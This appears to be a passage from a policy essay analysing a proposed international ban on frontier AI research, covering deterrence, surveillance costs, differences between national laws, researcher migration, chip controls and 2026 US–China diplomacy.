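Article IX would require each country to have an agency that tells researchers what the rules forbid, punishes those who break them, and provides a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. The text requires penalties that are proportionate and strong enough to deter, but sets no prison terms. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

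They also want to give researchers a reason to comply. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to work on peaceful projects. A ban on frontier research would put many well-paid people out of work, and without similar support some might accept an offer from a secret project.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book is accompanied by *Why a research ban?*, estimate that making the research illegal would deter 99.9% of people. If 50,000 people can contribute to frontier research, that leaves 50. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts people and the second measures effort. Fifty people with a government's money and chips could account for far more than 0.1% of the earlier effort.

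Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. The threat of twenty years in prison may not deter a researcher who sees almost no risk of detection. Shame might deter that researcher if colleagues regarded the work as a danger to everyone, but it would have less effect on researchers who believed they were about to cure cancer.

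Domestic penalties have the least effect on a secret state project, since the government that would have to prosecute the scientists also employs them. Scher proposes that leaders publicly declare participation a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He compares this to a 1973 order from the head of the CIA telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal powers. Such a declaration might encourage some whistleblowers, though a leader who secretly wanted the project could make the same declaration.

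### How much delay deterrence buys

Less effort should mean slower progress, but nobody knows by how much. Suppose that, at today's level of effort, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. A tenfold fall then takes

ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years

If the rate of progress varied with the square root of effort, then at 10% effort progress would continue at √0.1, or 32%, of its present rate, and the tenfold fall would take 6.6 years. At 1% effort it would take 21 years. The square-root relationship is only an illustration and isn't based on any study.

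Under other assumptions, the time is 2.1 / *e*^*a*, where *e* is the remaining share of effort and *a* describes how strongly progress depends on that effort. The square root corresponds to *a* = 0.5.

| How progress depends on effort | Value of *a* | Time at 10% effort | Time at 1% effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | 21 years | 210 years |
| Square root | 0.5 | 6.6 years | 21 years |
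| Fourth root | 0.25 | 3.7 years | 6.6 years |

If progress is proportional to effort, as in the earlier model of independent groups, even weak deterrence provides two decades. If most of today's researchers duplicate one another's work, progress may be closer to proportional to the fourth root of effort, and a ban that removes 99% of effort provides less than seven years. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, so the relationship between effort and progress matters to them at least as much as the number of people a law would deter.

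The delay also depends on the starting rate of progress. If the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, Scher's overall estimate for catch-up, the tenfold fall takes about nine months at today's level of research effort. Under the square-root assumption, it would take 2.4 years at 10% of that effort and 7.7 years at 1%. Automated research could shorten the delay. If AI systems multiplied the output of the remaining 1% by ten, progress would be as fast as at 10% effort, and the 21 years in the first example would become 6.6.

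### The cost of watching researchers

Most of the people under surveillance would be innocent. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow inspectors to monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted topics or were working in neighbouring fields. Scher and colleagues dropped "whereabouts" from their version, which makes it less intrusive but would also make it easier for a researcher to join a secret laboratory unnoticed.

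Interviewing researchers would take few staff. Two hours a year with each of 50,000 researchers comes to 100,000 hours, or full-time work for about 60 interviewers. Telling who is lying would be harder. Scher includes polygraphs among his mechanisms but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies. A polygraph test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, or 200 for each spy caught. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but at that rate investigators would spend nearly all their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

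A government could also abuse the system to silence critics or spy on foreign companies. Scher himself warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. He regards whistleblower channels as one of the safer mechanisms. The draft treaty would let a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, but in a country without independent courts, this oversight would discourage the researcher from reporting a secret government project.

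Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might hold unrivalled power. They think that under present conditions between one and ten people could end up with that control. To prevent abuse of the treaty, they also propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency. The strength of their argument depends on how likely a controllable superintelligence is, because the surveillance would start as soon as the treaty took effect, but the concentration of power they fear might never happen.

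Enforcement would also hinder lawful research. Researchers near the forbidden area might have to use monitored computers in secure rooms, without their own phones or laptops. If chips could run only approved models, an academic might need permission to test a model she had trained. A limit on code in training data would make new models worse at ordinary programming. Some researchers, including people working on safety, would probably leave these fields.

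A ban may also shift research towards secret government programmes. Today outsiders learn much about AI from papers, products and employees who speak publicly. If law-abiding companies and universities stopped, a larger share of the remaining work would be in military laboratories that disclose very little. Progress would probably be slower overall, but each government would know less about what its rivals were doing, and suspicion could lead it to start a secret project. Barnett points out that this problem exists even if a rival has no secret programme, because the rival still has to convince others that it has none.

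## How national rules differ and what that does to a common rule

A government can enforce a research ban only within its own territory, so a lasting halt would need similar laws wherever people can do the work. Today's laws differ widely. The United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom all allow research into better ways to train AI, but they regulate different things around it, such as chip exports, the sale of finished models or the movement of researchers.

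### Research under four legal systems

US export regulations restrict sensitive technology, and they treat showing it to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But they exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, which they define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, provided the researchers have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on it. A company that keeps a training method secret cannot use this exclusion, while a university that plans to put the same method online can. US law therefore gives the most freedom to the research that spreads fastest, which is the research a ban would most need to restrict.

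President Trump has not added restrictions on research. According to The Standard, his Executive Order 14409 rejects burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, though it includes some measures against national security risks. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. No court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

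Congress may take a different view starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote, but they can't pass restrictions alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. One bill now under revision would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement without banning it.

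The European Union regulates AI mainly as a product. Article 2(6) of its AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university or company can therefore try out a new training method without needing permission under the Act. Duties begin mostly when somebody sells or deploys the result, and they are heaviest for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that level, so officials may hear about a very large training run before the model goes on sale, but they would not hear about a discovery that let the developer stay below the threshold.

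A European research ban would also have to satisfy the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which scientific research "shall be free of constraint" (Article 13). EU law can limit this freedom only where the limit is necessary and proportionate.

Chinese officials can intervene earlier. Since December 2023, institutions whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas have had to set up ethics committees, which normally decide on a project within 30 days. Outside experts must then carry out a second review of a few kinds of project, including models able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for situations that endanger people. These categories concern what a system might do to people or public order, so a general training method would not clearly fit any of them.

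China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Restricted technologies need a licence, and "export" includes transfers through investment or technical cooperation. In 2020 the government added several uses of AI, including personalised recommendations, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Controls on people are less formal. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards whom they had met. Because these are reported instructions rather than published law, it is hard to know how widely officials apply them.

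Britain has no law on frontier AI. In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but its AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. For now, the government's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' agreement.

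Other British laws do affect research. Postgraduates from many countries, including China, need security clearance to study certain technical subjects. The government can also block transfers of sensitive technology. In 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

### One paper in four countries

Suppose a university team with foreign co-authors develops a method for training a model on computers in several cities. Computers training a model together normally exchange their adjustments after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which each cluster trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the clusters combine their results.

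When computing clusters train a model with 10 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, one exchange of results between them is 20 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the clusters exchange results after every step, they spend 94% of their time waiting (160 of every 170 seconds). Exchanging results only every 500 steps cuts this to 3% (160 of every 5,160 seconds). Universities could then pool their computers over ordinary connections, but a developer could use the same approach to hide a large training run from inspectors, which is why the MIRI draft treaty restricts research on such methods.

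The table shows how present law would treat the team's work, depending on where the team is based. In each case, one co-author is in China, or in the United States if the team is based in China.

| Team's base | Doing the research | Sharing drafts with the foreign co-author | Publishing | Likeliest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal | Outside export control if the team is free to publish | Legal | Giving the Chinese co-author access to advanced chips |
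| Germany | Outside the AI Act | Legal unless the method is on a control list or officials suspect military use | Legal | None until somebody sells or deploys a model |
| China | Legal, possibly after ethics review | May count as a technology export | Legal unless officials treat the method as restricted or secret | An export licence, or permission to travel to a conference |
| United Kingdom | Legal | As in Germany | Legal | Clearance for a foreign student, or a sale of the rights abroad |

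The team could probably publish in all four places. In the United States, the experiments would raise more legal problems than the paper, because sending H100 chips to China requires a licence. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese developers' use of such chips through data centres in other countries. In China, the method doesn't obviously match any of the AI technologies added to the catalogue in 2020, but officials can add others.

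If the United States alone adopted the treaty's research rules, the American co-authors would have to stop or work under monitoring, but their colleagues in Germany or Britain could still finish the paper and put it online. Anyone could then read the method, including people in the United States, although using it there might still be a crime.

### Research moves to the more permissive country

Researchers can also move. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell scientist, left California for Cambridge while US policy on embryonic stem cells was uncertain. Frontier AI researchers may find it easier to leave because so many already work abroad. MacroPolo, a US research group, studied researchers with papers accepted by the 2022 NeurIPS conference. China accounted for 47% of their first degrees but only 28% of their jobs, while the United States accounted for 18% of their first degrees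 and 42% of their jobs.

A simple calculation shows how movement weakens a ban. If a country has a share *s* of the world's research effort and a fraction *m* of its researchers continue abroad, the effort that remains is

1 − *s* × (1 − *m*)

If a country with half the research effort bans the work and 40% of its researchers leave to continue elsewhere, 70% of the original effort remains. When required compute falls threefold each year, a tenfold fall takes 2.1 years. If progress were proportional to effort, the same fall would take 3 years after the ban, or 4.2 years if nobody had left. This calculation leaves out access to chips. A researcher who moves to a country with few of them may continue to find ideas but be unable to prove them at scale.

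Companies move for similar reasons. In 2025 the Chinese start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export law. A government can try to control a company's research after the company leaves, but it has far more power over staff, code and patents still in the country.

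### The same words cover different work

American export rules count research as fundamental if researchers are free to publish it, even if it has a practical purpose. European and British rules exempt "basic scientific research", which they define as work not mainly directed at a practical aim. A more efficient training method meets the American definition if the team is free to publish it, but may not meet the European and British one because its purpose is practical.

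This difference has already led two democracies, both worried about bird flu, to treat nearly the same finding as a controlled export in one country and open science in the other. The Dutch government made Fouchier, a researcher in Rotterdam, apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to the American journal *Science*. Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, published similar work in *Nature* without one. Fouchier received the licence but challenged the need for it. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled against him, partly because it considered the work too practical to count as basic research. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed the licence, since he already had it.

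Governments use the word "superintelligence" even less consistently. The sponsors of the US ban bills mean AI that surpasses people across most fields, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that after Trump and Xi met in September, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to write "artificial intelligence" itself. A treaty that banned superintelligence without defining it could be read as banning only a hypothetical system or as banning ordinary chatbots too.

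Even if countries agree on a compute threshold, the consequences of crossing it can differ. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations is subject to extra duties in Europe, but the US House bill would pause work on it and the draft treaty would forbid it.

Secrecy makes it harder to agree on a common list of forbidden methods. If American officials classified a dangerous training method, they would have to describe it to China before the two countries could ban it together. If they left it off the list, Chinese researchers could legally discover and publish it. Carlsmith sees a similar problem with a regime that approves further work once it is safe. He thinks an international body would struggle to evaluate such work unless its members shared algorithms and other sensitive information, which companies and governments would be reluctant to do. A complete halt would avoid much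 of this problem, but he doubts that a halt could last long enough to postpone it.

### Why restraint costs the leader and the follower differently

A country that stops AI research gives up profit and military advantage if it is ahead, or the chance to catch up if it is behind. The financial cost to the United States would be large. CFR cites a projection that AI investment will reach as much as 2.5% of US national income in 2027, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. If China agreed to stop, it might have to accept second place permanently. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks.

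Cheating would also benefit the two sides differently. Suppose one country is 12 months ahead when both agree to stop for three years. If the other country secretly continues at a third of its former speed, it makes 12 months of progress and erases the lead. The leader therefore has reason to demand inspections strict enough to catch even slow violations. But inspectors might learn the leader's methods, which would help the other country.

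Even the choice of limit favours one side. If one country had 10 million advanced chips and another had 1 million, a cap of 1 million each would remove nine tenths of the first country's chips and none of the second's. Halving both stocks would reduce the gap from 9 million to 4.5 million but leave the first country with ten times as many. Naval powers argued over a similar choice when they negotiated the 1922 treaty that limited their battleships in proportion to existing strength. Japan accepted three fifths of the British or American tonnage, but many of its officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave.

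### What governments agreed in 2026

The broadest appeal of the year was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published on 21 September. Alexander Stubb, the president, organised it with Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway. The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain and South Africa. They asked companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

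The call for global oversight of frontier AI models does not restrict research. It doesn't ask for a slowdown or a pause, and the testing it proposes would come after a developer had made the discovery and trained the model. It isn't binding and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Explaining why Singapore signed, its prime minister said in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

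Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he welcomed the call but urged governments to go further and press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. That demand does concern research, but no government in the group adopted it in the text.

The United States and China negotiated separately. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments nevertheless announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

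Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the incident channel, each country would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, would have the channel cover accidents during AI research as well as deliberate attacks. Such reports could give both governments evidence about which experiments are dangerous, though neither would have to stop those experiments.

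The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

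The main result on AI concerned military use. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts how armed forces use AI and does not restrict research. It also requires little of either country, since few commanders would want a machine to start a war. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

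### Four forms of international rule

A treaty with a common technical body would address the mismatch of terms most directly. The body could define restricted methods once for all members and update the definitions as research progressed. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer is a precedent for updating rules. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on substances it already covers, and the change binds every member, including those that voted against it, but adding a new substance requires each country to ratify an amendment. An AI treaty with the same arrangement could lower a training threshold quickly but would be slower to add a new field of research.

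Stubb would prefer a new body within the United Nations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but leaves the form open because some governments distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre sees the G7 and G20 as more focused places to make progress. Within about six weeks in 2026, the G7 leaders met AI executives in France and the UN brought all 193 members together in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Agreement between Washington and Beijing has been much harder to arrange than such meetings. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, so the 56 Democratic senators would have to persuade at least 11 Republicans.

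A smaller coalition could act without China. High-end AI chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory, and Dutch and Japanese machines. If those five governments agreed on conditions for selling chips, they could make the largest-scale research difficult elsewhere. The Netherlands signed the September call, but the other four did not. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have coordinated some controls on chipmaking machines since 2023.

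Such a coalition would do little to restrict small experiments, and it wouldn't restrict its own members' research unless they also agreed to limits. It would also depend heavily on the United States, which has changed its policy several times. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, more than eight times as many as a 100,000-chip training run would use. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said that it had stopped shipping its H200 chip to China. In November the department tightened its controls with its rule on overseas data centres, and a bill before Congress would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

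Chip controls may also make a wider treaty less likely. China objected to the new rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to develop their own chips, although he thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, the coalition will lose much of its power over China, and inspectors will have another supply chain to watch.

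Governments could instead agree on a narrow minimum and leave each country free to add stricter rules. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) called for a similar agreement, by the end of 2026, on limits that no developer may cross. More than 300 prominent people supported the campaign, but governments had not reached such an agreement by early December. For research, the minimum could ban AI systems from developing their successors without human approval. Europe might also require review of certain large experiments, while Britain might keep only the minimum.

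A narrow agreement can still fail if some governments insist on a broader one. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human babies, which almost no government wanted to allow. The United States and others would accept only a ban that also covered cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries permitted. After more than three years of argument, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The narrower treaty might have passed if it had explicitly allowed countries to make stricter rules, but supporters of a full ban feared that a partial one would make research cloning look acceptable. Supporters of a complete halt to AI research may have the same fear about a ban limited to autonomous self-improvement.

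Under mutual recognition, each government would keep its own rules but accept another's review of a project. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has used this approach for chemical safety tests since 1981. If a laboratory follows agreed standards, other members accept its results without repeating the tests. Similarly, a hospital AI project approved in Germany would not need a second review in Britain. By contrast, China's current guidelines, from 2022, require international projects to pass ethics review in every partner's country.

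Mutual recognition suits exemptions better than bans because researchers could look for the most lenient reviewer. If each of four countries has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, a team that applies to all four has a 34% chance of getting at least one approval. Countries could reduce this risk by recording refusals in a shared register and forbidding rejected teams to reapply elsewhere.

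| Form of rule | Governments that must agree | What it could do about research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a technical body | The United States, China and most other countries able to do the research | Restrict methods and keep the definitions current | Requires the most trust between rivals |
| Coalition on chips | Five main supplier countries | Limit large experiments outside the coalition | Leaves small experiments and members' own work alone |
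| Narrow minimum | The United States and China at least | Ban a few dangerous practices | Allows most research on efficiency |
| Mutual recognition | Any two or more countries | Speed up harmless joint projects | Depends on the most lenient reviewer |

These forms can be combined. For example, the supplier countries could make compliance with a narrow minimum a condition of buying chips and use mutual recognition to spare medical research. That would give countries without much AI industry a reason to join, but China would be less likely to accept a rule that its rivals enforced by withholding chips.

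### Whether a major power would bind itself

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited regulation, considers bans and pauses largely futile. He argues that no major power will agree in advance to stop developing its abilities while adversaries advance theirs openly or in secret. He also warns that reducing one danger to humanity can increase another, including war. Trying to enforce a ban by force would be an obvious example. He thinks agreements can help against some malicious uses of AI, but he would rely mainly on continual communication and informal norms while the United States kept up with its rivals.

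The events of 2026 mostly support his prediction. The two leading countries did not join the September call, and their own agreements did not restrict research. McGuire thinks the September summit may have produced nearly as much as the present relationship allows. Bessent argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

People who favour restraint reply that a dangerous enough technology threatens the winner of a race as well as the loser. Carlsmith argues that anyone who admits that survival might require slowing AI, but refuses to prepare for it, is in effect planning to die if slowing proves necessary. He shares some of the sceptics' worries, including that restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage, but thinks countries should at least build the ability to stop. Stubb likewise believes that some safeguards would serve both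 American and Chinese interests. There is a precedent in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to restrict missile defences, which they made partly because each feared what unlimited competition would lead to.

How far this reply succeeds depends on how likely leaders think a disaster is. Suppose a country values winning the race at 10, a disaster at −100 and mutual restraint at 5. If it races alone and the chance of disaster is *p*, the expected value is

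10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110 × *p*

Racing is better than mutual restraint only if *p* is below about 4.5%. Racing is worth 7.8 when *p* is 2% and −1 when it is 10%. The values are invented, but they show how two governments with the same interests could choose differently because one takes the danger more seriously.

Believing in the danger isn't enough to make a country hold back, though, if its rival races regardless, because the rival's system could still cause the disaster. In the same example, a country that stays out then expects −100 × *p*. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, and a second competitor adds no risk, it expects 5 × (1 − *p*) more. Racing is therefore better for any *p* below 1 unless the country has good evidence that its rival has stopped. This is why Brakel wants governments to invest now in hardware for verifying an agreement between the United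 States and China, before either has promised to restrict anything.
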